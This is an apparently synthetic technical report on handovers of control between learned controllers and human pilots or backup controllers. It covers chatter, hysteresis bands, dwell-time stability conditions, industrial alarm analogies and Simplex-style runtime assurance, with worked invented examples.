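# Repeated handovers between machine and human in continuous control: chatter, hysteresis and dwell times

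## Deferring control repeatedly instead of once

A computer can control an aircraft, car or robot arm for part of a task, and a person can control it for the rest. A *handover* is a transfer of control between the two in either direction. *Authority* is the power to determine the control inputs at a given moment. Many newer systems use a learned controller, a program that engineers train on examples to turn sensor readings into control inputs. Such a controller can work well in familiar conditions and fail in unfamiliar ones, so designers give it a way to bring in a person. *Deferral* is a machine's decision to let a human act in its place.

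Roboticists have an older name, traded control, for arrangements in which human and machine alternate. In their survey *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues note that frequent switching can be a difficulty in one common kind, where handovers are triggered by the robot's confidence, which rises and falls during the task. The theory of deferral developed around a simpler problem in which this cannot happen.

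### One case, one decision

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. Given a single case, such as a chest X-ray, it either answers or passes the case to a doctor. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) assigns each option a penalty that depends on the true answer and the prediction of whoever answers, classifier or doctor. The aim is to minimize the expected total penalty.

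For a classifier that is already trained, the best rule is short. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, trace it to work by Chow from 1970. Defer exactly when

E[machine's loss − human's loss | this case] ≥ c,

where c is the cost of asking. Suppose that an error costs one and a correct answer nothing. The expected loss is then just the probability of being wrong, and with c = 0 the rule becomes the one in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026): defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. If the classifier would be right 80% of the time on such an X-ray and the doctor 90%, deferral saves a tenth of an error on average, and it pays as long as asking costs no more than that. A case that is hard for the machine is not enough. If the doctor would also be right only 80% of the time, asking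 gains nothing.

Each case ends with the answer. The next X-ray belongs to another patient, and the choice about the first does not affect it.

### What changes when the decision recurs

A controller that steers something must decide again whether to defer at the next time step, perhaps a tenth of a second later, while still handling the same case. A *switching policy* is the rule that determines who has control at each time step. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, call it myopic to reapply the one-shot rule at every step, because the current action affects the state in which the next decision is made. In the courses of treatment they study, calling in a clinician too late may allow irreversible harm, while calling too early adds unnecessary work.

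Their remedy is to compare deferring now with deferring one step later, with all possible later deferrals counted in the forecast of each. In their notation the value V of a course of action is higher when outcomes are better, and the system defers when

P(V[wait] < V[defer now] − c) > τ,

that is, when the probability that waiting is worse, by more than the cost of deferral, exceeds a safety threshold τ.

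This deals with the short-sightedness but ignores who acted one step earlier, which matters a good deal for an aircraft. Every deferral has the same cost c, and the rule's only inputs are the patient's state and the time. Ten deferrals in one block therefore incur the same total cost as ten scattered among the machine's own steps. That may be harmless in a clinic, where a step can last for hours.

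Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, add the missing piece. Their switching policy takes two inputs, the state and the identity of whoever had control last, and the total cost of a run is a sum over its time steps:

cost of the action in that state + cost of giving control to this agent + cost of switching from the previous agent.

The last term is the *switching cost*, the loss in time, workload or risk charged to each handover. They include it because every handover puts extra cognitive load on the human, so of two patterns with equal performance and equal amounts of human control, the one with fewer switches is better. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) similarly compares the expected future cost with the human in control against the expected future cost with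 the machine in control, plus the cost of changing over.

A person also needs time to take over. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) notes that before helping a robot, a supervisor has to break off whatever else they are doing, acquire control, and understand the situation well enough to act sensibly. A penalty for each switch captures some of this but probably not all. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that agents behave the same whether or not a switch has just occurred. But a pilot presumably flies worse in the first second after a handover than half a minute later, so an estimate of human performance based on pilots who were already flying will make the handover look better than it is.

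### An approach with one threshold

This example and its numbers are invented. A learned controller flies an airliner's approach, the descent towards the runway. Ten times a second it computes a *deferral score*, here an estimate between 0 and 1 of the risk that it will mishandle the next part of the descent. The switching policy has a single threshold of 0.60. The pilot has control when the score is above the threshold, and the controller has control otherwise.

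The air is gusty and the score hovers near the threshold for three seconds.

| Time | Deferral scores, one every 0.1 s | In control (M = machine, H = human) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.9 s | 0.52, 0.55, 0.57, 0.61, 0.58, 0.59, 0.62, 0.63, 0.59, 0.61 | M M M H M M H H M H |
| 1.0–1.9 s | 0.58, 0.57, 0.62, 0.64, 0.61, 0.59, 0.63, 0.58, 0.56, 0.61 | M M H H H M H M M H |
| 2.0–2.9 s | 0.59, 0.57, 0.55, 0.58, 0.54, 0.56, 0.53, 0.49, 0.47, 0.46 | M M M M M M M M M M |

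At 0.3 s the score reaches 0.61 and the pilot gets control of the aircraft. A tenth of a second later the score is 0.58 and the controller has control again. The pilot gets it back at 0.6 s, loses it at 0.8 s, gets it at 0.9 s and loses it at 1.0 s. By the end, control has changed hands twelve times. The pilot has had it for nine steps in six separate spells, the longest lasting 0.3 s. The pilot could hardly have said at any given moment who was flying, a danger in itself that accident investigators call mode confusion. The score stayed between 0.56 and 0.64 throughout these handovers.

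*Chatter* means rapid, repeated handovers that serve no purpose in the task. All twelve handovers in the table are chatter. Nobody can take hold of an airliner, judge its path and correct it in 0.3 s, so the pilot's six spells in control did not help the approach.

### Rules that limit handovers

A *hysteresis band* is the gap between the threshold for handing control to the human and a lower threshold for returning it to the machine. While the score is inside the band, whoever has control keeps it. With the return threshold at 0.50, the pilot takes control at 0.3 s and keeps it until the score drops to 0.49 at 2.7 s.

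A *dwell time* is the minimum time a controller keeps authority after a handover. With the original single threshold and a dwell time of one second, the pilot flies from 0.3 s to 1.5 s. The machine then keeps control until at least 2.5 s, even though the score is above 0.60 again at 1.6 s and 1.9 s.

A *persistence timer* triggers a handover only after a condition has held for a set time. If the timer requires three scores in a row on the other side of the threshold, the pilot takes over at 1.4 s and the controller resumes at 2.2 s.

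A *latch* is a handover that stays in force until someone deliberately reverses it. The pilot receives control of the aircraft at 0.3 s and keeps it, however low the score falls, until he or she presses a button to re-engage the controller.

An *episode-level handover* transfers control for a whole stretch of the task and ends on a stated condition, so the switching policy does not decide afresh at each step who has control. For example, the pilot might have control from 0.3 s until touchdown, which ends the handover without a button press.

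Over the same thirty scores the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Pilot first has control | Handovers | Steps flown by pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold, 0.60 | 0.3 s | 12 | 9 |
| Hysteresis band, 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.3 s | 2 | 24 |
| Dwell time, 1 s | 0.3 s | 2 | 12 |
| Persistence timer, 3 scores | 1.4 s | 2 | 8 |
| Latch | 0.3 s | 1 | 27 |
| Episode-level, to touchdown | 0.3 s | 1 | 27 |

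Every remedy removes the chatter, and each sends the bill somewhere else. The band, the latch and the episode-level handover give the pilot more flying. The dwell time leaves the machine in control at moments when its score is over the threshold. The persistence timer brings the pilot in 1.1 s after the first crossing, and if the first crossing was a real warning, that second is lost. (Bands and dwell times are closer relatives than they look: *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) contains a proof that, under its assumptions, a hysteresis band enforces a minimum time between switches.)

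Designers often combine these rules. In *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026), a two-armed robot and a human operator trade control. Each direction of handover has its own threshold and persistence count, and one contrary reading resets that count to zero. While the operator works, the robot's policy keeps proposing actions in the background, which the system uses to determine when the policy is fit to resume control.

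Three other recent systems call on a second AI model instead of a person. *Calibrating World Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a hysteresis band on an estimated probability of success. A robot's fast policy hands control to a slower agent, built on the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, when the estimate falls below one threshold. The fast policy resumes when the estimate reaches a second threshold, which the designer can set higher. The estimate runs opposite to a deferral score, because a low value triggers the handover.

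*Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (Sun, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a system that hands over to the same model when four of the last five scores exceed a threshold. After each call for help, the system pauses for six queries to the robot's policy before it can call again, which is close to a dwell time. A second, higher threshold overrides the pause and triggers a handover at once. This is a sensible way to keep the pause from delaying help in an emergency.

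Sun and colleagues' results also show a limit of persistence rules, which filter out brief jumps in a score but not a score that stays too high for a long stretch. On one set of simulated tasks, the robot called for help in 19 of 50 episodes. When they restarted the robot's own policy from the states where it first called, it succeeded without help in 91 of 95 trials.

*VLA Handover* (Nishio, 2026) comes closest to the one-shot case. A robot runs a small model on board, and at the first alert a larger model on a server takes over for the rest of the episode. The paper's general formulation allows control to pass back, but the working system never does this. Chatter is therefore impossible, but a false alert leaves the larger model in control for the rest of the task. Before the larger model takes over, the robot opens its gripper and moves its arm back to the starting position, which takes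 up to 80 control steps, or four seconds. Unlike a person, a server has no other work to interrupt and no situation to recall, so the figures from these three systems are of little use for estimating how often a person could tolerate a handover.

### Counting the burden

Hoque and colleagues, whose LazyDAgger is a method for training a robot with occasional help from a human supervisor, put the supervisor's side of the trade-off into one line:

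B = L·C + D

B is the supervisor's expected burden in an episode, L is the time lost per switch, C is the expected number of switches in both directions, and D is the expected number of control steps the human performs. The unit of time is one human action.

Their worked example holds D fixed and compares two supervisors who each perform twenty actions. One takes control ten times, for two actions each time, which requires twenty switches and takes 20L + 20 in total. The other takes control twice, for ten actions each time, which requires four switches and takes 4L + 20. If switching took no time, both totals would be 20. If a switch takes as long as ten actions, the totals are 220 and 60.

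On the invented approach D does change from rule to rule. The single threshold costs 12L + 9 and the hysteresis band 2L + 24, so the band is the lighter burden as soon as a switch costs more than one and a half steps, or 0.15 s. The persistence timer comes to 2L + 8, less than the band or the dwell time whatever L may be. It gets there partly by leaving the pilot out for an extra 1.1 s, and B has no term for what the aircraft does meanwhile. (Hoque and colleagues handle the quality of the robot's behaviour separately. They train the robot to match its supervisor while B stays below a limit.)

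They also assume that the task can pause while control changes hands. A robot smoothing a piece of cloth can wait for its supervisor to walk over. For the aircraft, if each switch takes the pilot just one second, or ten steps, the single threshold takes up 12 × 10 + 9 = 129 steps, or 12.9 seconds, of the pilot's time within a three-second window. That is possible only if the approach pauses at every handover. An aircraft in flight can't pause, so each of the six spells ends before the pilot is ready to use it.

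## Theory: why a single threshold switches back and forth

In the invented approach, noise from gusts pushed the deferral score back and forth across 0.60. Chatter can also arise in still air, because the handover itself can move the score across the threshold. Suppose the pilot takes over and steadies the aircraft, which lowers the score. The controller gets the aircraft back and runs into the same difficulty as before, so the score climbs again, and a moment later the pilot is back in control.

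Engineers in power stations and chemical plants have met both, because an industrial alarm also compares a number with a limit. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) describes an alarm at a Chinese power plant that went off whenever the hottest and coolest of 54 temperature sensors differed by more than 8 °C. Sensor noise set it off 105 times in one hour, and no alarm lasted longer than two seconds. In another example, repeated on–off actions by a control system made a measurement rise and fall every 43 minutes, and an alarm switched on and off with each cycle. Averaging the measurement over a few seconds would not smooth out a cycle that long.

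### When the handover moves the score

A small invented model shows how smoothing affects the second kind of chatter. The deferral score moves toward 0.70 while the controller is flying and toward 0.50 while the pilot is flying, covering a tenth of the remaining distance every tenth of a second. The threshold is 0.60, and there is no noise. Once the score reaches the threshold, control changes hands at every step, or 600 times a minute, while the score alternates between roughly 0.595 and 0.605.

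If the switching policy instead uses the average of the last ten scores, handovers drop to about 70 a minute. But the average lags behind the score, so each side keeps control for a while after the score crosses the threshold, and the score swings more widely, between about 0.56 and 0.64.

The same average works well against noise because independent errors partly cancel. The average of ten readings has about a third of the noise of a single reading. If the true score lies one standard deviation below the threshold, single readings exceed it 16% of the time, and the average of ten exceeds it less than 0.1% of the time.

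A hysteresis band slows the noise-free cycle but does not always end it. With thresholds of 0.55 and 0.65, control changes hands every eleven steps, or about 55 times a minute. A return threshold below 0.50 ends the cycle, but only because the pilot never gives control back.

Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems*, address chattering by changing the controllers instead of the score. In their design, which they try on a model of a four-rotor drone, any controller may fly the drone while it is well inside a region computed to be safe, and a safety controller takes over at the edge. They call chattering a common problem in such systems and prevent it by making the control inputs continuous across the changeover. A designer can't do this with a human pilot, because the designer doesn't control the pilot's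 inputs.

A machine can still finish its task when control cycles, though this is limited reassurance for a person who has to take part in the cycle. Sprague and Ögren (2023), in *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers*, prove that a robot whose controllers take turns in cycles can still reach its goal under certain conditions. Earlier proofs did not cover such cycles.

### How often noise alone switches control

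Noise does most damage when the score's average lies exactly on the threshold. If the noise is independent from step to step, each score is then a coin toss, above or below with probability 1/2 whatever the last one was. Two successive scores fall on opposite sides half the time. At ten steps a second that comes to 300 handovers a minute. (The invented approach, with twelve handovers in three seconds, had a rate of 240.)

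Successive scores from a real controller usually resemble each other, since an aircraft's situation changes little in a tenth of a second. Let r be the correlation between one score and the next, 0 for independent scores and 1 for identical ones, and let the noise be Gaussian, which means that it follows the bell curve. Measure the score from the threshold, in standard deviations. If the present score is X, the next one is

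rX + √(1 − r²)·Y,

where Y is fresh noise, independent of X. Plot X and Y as a point on a plane. The noise has no preferred direction, so the point is equally likely to lie at any angle around the origin. One straight line through the origin divides the points where the present score is above the threshold from those where it is below. Another line does the same for the next score, and the angle between the two lines is arccos(r). A handover happens when the point lies in either of the opposite wedges where the two scores disagree. Together the wedges take up 2·arccos(r) of the full circle, 2π, so

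P(handover at a given step) = arccos(r)/π.

With r = 0 this is 1/2 again. At r = 0.95 it is 0.101, or about 61 handovers a minute, and at r = 0.99 it is 0.045, or 27 a minute. Raising r from 0.95 to 0.99 therefore shrinks its distance from 1 by a factor of five but reduces handovers only by a factor of a little over two. The size of the noise does not appear in the formula, so as long as the average stays on the threshold, a score with tiny fluctuations switches as often as one with large ones.

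These are high rates by the standards of a control room. Kondaveeti (2013), in *Advanced Analysis and Redesign of Industrial Alarm Systems*, measures alarm chatter as the average of 1/gap, where the gap is the number of seconds between one alarm and the next. An alarm that sounds every ten seconds scores 0.1. Kondaveeti sets the cut-off for the worst chattering alarms at 0.05, based on an industry rule of thumb of three alarms a minute. Only every second handover goes to the pilot, but that is still about 30 a minute at r = 0.95 and 13 at r = 0.99.

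### A band or a timer against noise

The single threshold can be split in two, with handover to the pilot at h above the score's average and return to the controller at h below it. While the controller is flying, it hands over at the first score more than h above the average. If each step has probability p of producing such a score, the mean wait is 1/p steps. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, h = 2s gives p = 0.0228 and a mean wait of 44 steps, or 4.4 seconds. At h = 3s the mean wait is 741 steps, more than a minute. By symmetry, the pilot keeps control for the same mean time.

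For a persistence timer, let W(n) be the mean number of steps until n scores in a row are above the threshold, and p the chance that any one of them is. The score must first manage n − 1 in a row, which takes W(n − 1) steps, and then one more step decides. With probability 1 − p that step falls below the threshold and the count starts again from zero. So

W(n) = W(n − 1) + 1 + (1 − p)·W(n), which gives W(n) = (W(n − 1) + 1)/p.

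Requiring several scores in a row lengthens the wait without moving the threshold. When the average score is on the threshold, p = 1/2, and the expected wait is 2 steps for a single score, 6 for two in a row, 14 for three and 2,046 for ten, which is nearly three and a half minutes.

Alarm engineers use both devices, calling the hysteresis band a deadband and the persistence timer a delay-timer. In Kondaveeti's records, a density alarm with a 1% deadband sounded 1,248 times in about a month. After engineers widened the deadband to 5%, the alarm sounded 44 times in a similar period, and the chatter index fell from 0.0848 to 0.0021. A flow alarm already had a 5% deadband but still sounded 218 times because the measurement was noisy. Averaging over five readings reduced that to 26. The engineers chose both changes from experience, without considering how much later a real fault would raise the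 alarm, so these figures show only the benefit.

### Noise with a memory

The wait of 2,046 steps depends heavily on the assumption that successive scores are independent. At r = 0.95 a score above the threshold will probably be above it at the next step too, and runs of ten become common. As an approximation, suppose that the score changes sides with probability q = 0.101 at every step, regardless of its earlier history. The mean wait for ten in a row on the other side is then

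(2/(1 − q)⁹ − 1)/q ≈ 42 steps,

or about four seconds. Without any timer, control would change hands every ten steps on average. So a timer that lengthens the interval a thousandfold with independent noise lengthens it roughly fourfold here. (The approximation leaves out that a score which has only just crossed is likelier to cross back than one that crossed long ago.)

Hospital alarms have the same weakness. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reports that in an intensive care unit, a 14-second alarm delay cut false alarms by 50% and a 19-second delay cut them by 67%. Among 316,688 alarms from 6,701 trauma patients, a two-second delay would have removed 25% and a five-second delay 49%. If each second's reading were a coin toss, a 14-second delay would let through about one alarm every nine hours, but real signals stay over the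 limit for long stretches, even when nothing is wrong with the patient.

With a hysteresis band, correlated noise takes longer than independent noise of the same overall spread to carry the score from one threshold to the other, because each move is small. At r = 0.95 and h = 2s, the mean wait is a few hundred steps instead of 44. Correlation can still cause frequent switching if it leads the designer to make the band too narrow. Suppose the designer assumes the noise is independent and estimates its size from how far the score jumps from one step to the next. Independent noise produces jumps with a standard deviation of 1.41s, but at r = 0.95 the standard deviation is only 0.32s, so the designer will underestimate the noise by a factor of about 4.5. A band meant to reach two standard deviations on each side will then reach less than half of one, and the score will cross it often as it slowly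 wanders.

*Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) describes a similar error in detectors that compare a system's sensor readings with a model's predictions. The differences between the two are correlated, so false-alarm rates calculated by treating them as independent are consistently wrong. The paper's remedy is to simulate the system for a long time at each of many thresholds, record the false alarms, and choose a threshold from the resulting table. The same could be done for a deferral score, and for a real aircraft this seems wiser than relying on any formula in this section.

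### The price of waiting

A rule that ignores noise for longer will generally also ignore a real rise in risk for longer. Adnan, Izadi and Chen (2011) quantify this trade-off in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*. A false alarm is on when nothing is wrong, and a missed alarm is off during a fault. The detection delay is the number of readings between the start of a fault and the alarm.

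For a deadband, let p₁ be the chance that a reading lies above the upper limit when nothing is wrong, and p₂ the chance that it lies below the lower limit. The alarm turns on with probability p₁ and off with probability p₂, so in the long run it is falsely on for a fraction p₁/(p₁ + p₂) of the time. During a fault the corresponding chances are q₂ above the upper limit and q₁ below the lower one. The alarm is then wrongly off for a fraction q₁/(q₁ + q₂) of the time, and the mean delay is

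(p₁q₁ + p₂(1 − q₂)) / (q₂(p₁ + p₂)).

The delay equals the chance that the alarm is off at the fault's first reading, divided by the chance q₂ that each later reading turns it on. Raising the upper limit lowers q₂ and so lengthens the delay.

Adnan and colleagues also analyze a delay-timer that requires the same number of consecutive readings to raise the alarm as to clear it. They set the threshold so that false and missed alarms are equally common.

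| Readings in a row | False alarms, and also missed alarms | Mean delay, in readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.26% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 13.76% | 1.26 |
| 3 | 6.37% | 2.89 |
| 4 | 2.63% | 5.04 |
| 5 | 1.01% | 7.66 |

If a plant will accept at most 4% false alarms, 3% missed alarms and a delay of six readings, only the timer with four readings qualifies. (The columns do not quite belong together. The missed-alarm rates fit a fault whose readings have a standard deviation of 2, while the delays fit a variance of 2. With one spread throughout, either the delays would be longer or the missed alarms rarer. The direction of the trade is the same.)

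The threshold and the timer both affect the result, so it makes little sense to tune them one at a time. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) searches jointly over the alarm threshold and the length of a persistence timer. The alarms come from software that monitors business processes and alerts when a learned model predicts an undesired outcome.

Alarm theory applies only partly to handovers. Adnan and colleagues' model assumes that the chance of a high reading depends on whether there is a fault, not on whether the alarm is on. That assumption fails when a deferral score falls because the pilot has taken over, so formulas for false alarms and delay are of little use in describing the cycle that follows.

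For noise alone, the same arithmetic gives the delay before a pilot gets control. Suppose the noise is independent, the controller is flying, and the timer's count is zero. The average score has been at the original threshold, then suddenly rises by a multiple of the noise's standard deviation, s. The table gives the mean number of steps until the handover.

| Rule | No rise | Rise of s | Rise of 2s | Rise of 4s |
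|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Band, 2s above and below | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Timer, ten in a row | 2,046 | 29 | 11 | 10 |
| Band, return threshold alone lowered by 2s | 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A long wait is good in the first column, where there is no new danger, and bad in the others. The symmetric band reacts slowly to a small rise in risk, but with almost no delay when the risk jumps well past its upper threshold. The timer takes at least ten steps, or one second here, however high the score. Letting a higher score override the timer, as Sun and colleagues did with their robot's pause between calls for help, would remove that second in the worst cases.

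### Lowering only the return threshold

The last row of the table matches the first. As in the invented approach, lowering only the return threshold does not delay the first handover. This is consistent with the deadband formula, in which the lower limit has no effect on q₂, the chance that a faulty reading turns the alarm on.

The drawback is that the pilot's spells get longer. If the average score is on the handover threshold and the return threshold is 2s below it, the controller keeps the aircraft for two steps on average and the pilot for 44. Handovers drop from 300 a minute to 26, but the pilot flies 96% of the time instead of half. If the return threshold is 4s below the handover threshold, which makes the band as wide as the symmetric one in the table, the pilot's average spell is nearly 53 minutes. An average score exactly on the handover threshold is an extreme case, and perhaps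 a pilot should be flying then anyway. But even when the average is one standard deviation below the handover threshold, setting the return threshold 2s below the handover threshold raises the pilot's share from 16% to 50%.

Timers allow the same choice, because an *on-delay* makes an alarm wait before it sounds and an *off-delay* makes it wait before it clears. Kondaveeti examined one industrial alarm and found that more than half of its activations cleared within five seconds, so a five-second on-delay would have prevented them. A five-second off-delay would have removed 70% of the activations by joining those that followed closely on one another, and it would not have delayed any detection. Kondaveeti therefore considers a pure off-delay safe to use. That is reasonable for an alarm, because a warning light that stays on for five more seconds hardly affects the operator. An off-delay on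 a handover has a larger effect, because somebody has to fly the aircraft during those five seconds.

Kondaveeti's thesis also tests a latch, which this report calls a dwell time. It doesn't significantly improve accuracy, and longer latches shift the balance towards false alarms. An off-delay does better because it clears the alarm only after a run of normal readings, whereas once a dwell time has run out, a single reading that happens to be normal is enough to clear it.

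None of this removes the cause of a cycle that the handovers themselves produce. In the noise-free model, lowering the return threshold to 0.55 and leaving the other at 0.60 still gives about 110 handovers a minute. The pilot flies seven of every eleven steps, and the controller has the same difficulty each time it gets the aircraft back.

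## Theory: minimum times between switches and guarantees of stability

Chatter wastes a pilot's time and can upset the aircraft. Two controllers that can each steady a machine alone can drive it out of control when they take turns too quickly. This can happen even if both are computers that need no time to take over.

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (Nakamura, Ito and Ishii, 2026) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The system is described by two numbers that behave like a position error and a velocity. At each step, whichever controller has authority adjusts the velocity. One of the two controllers compared here is forceful and the other is gentle. The table lists the size of the combined deviation, calculated from the paper's equations without disturbances, for a system that starts with a position error of 1 and a velocity of 0.

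| Step | Forceful controller alone | Gentle controller alone | The two alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 20 | below 0.001 | 0.006 | 6.8 |

The forceful controller responds to the initial error with a velocity of −3.2, which carries the position past zero to −0.5 by the second step. If it keeps control for that step, it reverses the velocity to +1.5 and the position moves back toward zero. If the gentle controller takes the step instead, the velocity is still −1.4 and the position keeps moving away from zero. In the long run, each round of alternation increases the deviation by 18%.

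### How long each controller needs

Each controller therefore needs enough time to reduce the deviation before the next switch. Hespanha and Morse showed how much time is enough in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999). They measure the system's deviation from its desired state with a Lyapunov function, V, an energy-like quantity that is zero when there is no deviation and grows roughly with the square of the deviation. Each controller has its own V.

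While a controller has authority, its V shrinks at a rate of at least λ, so after t seconds no more than e^(−λt) of it is left. At a switch, the other controller's V takes over as the measure. The system has not moved, but the new function may give the same state a larger value, up to μ times as large. After N switches in T seconds,

V(end) ≤ μ^N · e^(−λT) · V(start).

Now suppose that N never exceeds N₀ + T/τ, where τ is the average time between switches and N₀ is an allowance for bursts. The bound becomes

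V(end) ≤ μ^(N₀) · e^(−(λ − ln μ/τ)·T) · V(start).

V dies away if λ is larger than ln μ/τ, which is the same as

τ > ln μ / λ.

If μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the average time between switches must exceed ln(4)/0.5 = 1.386/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. With a switch every two seconds, V could grow by a factor of 4 × e^(−1) = 1.47 from one switch to the next, but with a switch every four seconds it shrinks to 4 × e^(−2) = 0.54 of its value or less.

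The allowance N₀ can permit rapid bursts of handovers. The invented approach had twelve handovers in three seconds, but a long quiet period afterwards would bring the average interval back above 2.8 seconds. The condition would then hold with N₀ = 11, but the factor μ^(N₀) would be about four million. Since V scales with the square of the deviation, the deviation could in principle reach about two thousand times its initial size before the guaranteed decay began. This is a worst case and real behaviour would be milder, but a guarantee of eventual recovery is of little use to an aircraft about to land, so a strict minimum for every interval is safer than an average.

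The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a system may tolerate faster switching than the formula allows. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* proves the condition and tests it on two simulated controllers with μ = 2.2 and λ = 0.609 per second, for which the formula gives a minimum of 1.30 seconds between switches. The limit in the simulation is near 1.2 seconds according to the text and near 1.35 seconds according to a caption. The first figure is consistent with the theorem, but the second would mean that the system was unstable at some intervals above 1.30 seconds, presumably because μ and λ in this test are estimates and not proven bounds.

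### A filter that enforces the minimum

Nakamura and colleagues work in steps instead of seconds and measure the deviation directly. Under any one of their controllers, and leaving disturbances aside, the deviation after t steps is at most κρ^t times its starting size. The number κ is the overshoot factor, which allows for a controller that makes matters worse before it makes them better. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the deviation that remains from one step to the next once the overshoot is accounted for. If a controller keeps authority for τ steps, the next one inherits at most κρ^τ times the earlier deviation. That factor is below 1 when

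τ > log κ / log(1/ρ).

This has the same form as ln μ/λ, with the possible growth in the numerator and the speed of decay in the denominator. In the paper's example, κ = 5.2 and ρ = 0.78 give 6.6, which rounds up to a dwell time of seven steps.

A learning algorithm proposes a controller at each step, and a *dwell-time filter* ignores its proposals for seven steps after every switch. Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter with costs chosen to encourage frequent switching between a forceful and a gentle controller. Without the filter, both the costs and the deviations were far larger. In another test the costs changed at random, and removing the filter made little difference, because it helps only when something drives the switching fast enough.

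Seven steps is also the minimum, and it gives only a weak guarantee. With disturbances of at most 0.2 per step and a start from zero, the paper's formula limits the deviation only to about 289. A dwell time of fourteen steps would lower that limit to 34. The simulated deviations were much smaller than these limits. A designer who wants the system to stay near its target, rather than merely keep its deviation finite, should choose a dwell time well above the threshold.

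### How a hysteresis band sets a minimum time

A timer enforces a dwell time directly, but a hysteresis band also guarantees one if the deferral score cannot jump. After a handover at the upper threshold, the score has to cross the whole band before control can return. If the band has width w and the score changes by at most M per second, the crossing takes at least w/M seconds.

The proof in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* covers bands whose width depends on the state of the system. The thresholds lie at +h and −h, so the width is 2h, and the minimum time is

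2h/M,

with the smallest h and the largest M found anywhere in the system's range. If this exceeds ln μ/λ, the band alone satisfies the stability condition. The designer can still widen the band in states where the score moves quickly, which removes needless switches there, but the guaranteed minimum depends on the narrowest part.

On the invented approach, the band between 0.50 and 0.60 guarantees only 0.2 seconds between switches, because the score changed by as much as 0.05 between successive readings, or 0.5 per second. The pilot kept control for 2.4 seconds only because the gusts happened to die down slowly. To guarantee 2.8 seconds, the band would need a width of 1.4, but the score runs only from 0 to 1. The designer therefore has to add a clock or find a score that changes more slowly.

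The proof also requires a score that varies smoothly with the state. Noise that is independent from one step to the next violates this requirement, and a learned risk estimate may jump because of a single misleading camera image.

### Runtime assurance

The dwell-time theorems treat the controllers alike, but in *runtime assurance* a monitor lets an unverified controller run the machine and replaces it with a trusted backup when safety is threatened. A prominent form is the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues described in 2001. It combines a high-performance controller, a simpler backup that engineers have shown to be safe, and a decision module that chooses between them. The high-performance controller may be a learned one that nobody can verify.

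Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, build this arrangement into a programming framework for robots and test it on drones. The decision module checks the drone's state once in every decision period, Δ. While the unverified controller is flying, the module computes whether any control inputs could take the drone out of the safe region within 2Δ. If so, the backup takes over. A look-ahead of only Δ would be too short, because a drone could pass one check and reach the edge of the safe region just as the next check began. A look-ahead of 2Δ always leaves the backup at least one decision period to act before the drone can reach the edge.

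Control goes back to the unverified controller only when the drone has reached a smaller region inside the safe one. No controller can take the drone from anywhere in this inner region to outside the safe region within 2Δ.

Suppose a drone can fly at up to 5 metres per second (an invented figure) and stop at once. In one of the framework's examples Δ is 150 milliseconds, so the drone can cover 1.5 metres in 2Δ, and the backup takes over whenever a wall is closer than that. If the inner region starts 3 metres from the wall, the drone needs at least 0.3 seconds to get from there to the takeover point. The 1.5 metres between them are a hysteresis band, and the drone's top speed is M.

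The framework's conditions guarantee the unverified controller only one period of control after it gets the drone back, and they do not require a wide gap between the two boundaries. Desai and colleagues note that a short period and a large inner region give the unverified controller more flying time but may cause more switching, and they leave the choice to the programmer. With a period of 150 milliseconds, the rules could permit as many as 400 switches a minute, which a software backup can handle.

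### Why only the return waits

A delay in switching to the backup is more serious than a delay in switching back. If the module switches to the backup too late, the machine may reach a state from which the backup can no longer recover, and the safety proof no longer holds. If the module returns control late, the machine flies or drives more slowly for a while. The backup can keep control indefinitely because, by assumption, the system stays in the safe region while the backup has control.

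Nakamura and colleagues' filter locks control in both directions. That is acceptable in their setting because every candidate controller is stabilizing. With an unverified controller, the same lock would prevent the backup from taking over again just after it had returned control, when trouble may well recur.

Delaying switches in only one direction can still satisfy the average dwell-time condition, but the controller that has to wait before handing over must then stay in control long enough to cover both switches in each round trip. With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5, a backup that can regain control immediately must keep it for at least about 5.5 seconds each time, twice the roughly 2.8 seconds needed per switch. This assumes that V does not grow while the unverified controller is in control. If V grows at a rate of 0.5 per second during a two-second spell under that controller, the backup needs another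 two seconds to undo the growth.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, measure how much performance is lost by delaying the return to the learned controller. Their delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of a planned path. The learned controller can drive it at up to 1 metre per second, while the backup, a simple steering rule, is limited to half that speed. They simulated the backup from 11,907 starting states, on 100 random paths each, to find which states it could recover from and how long recovery took.

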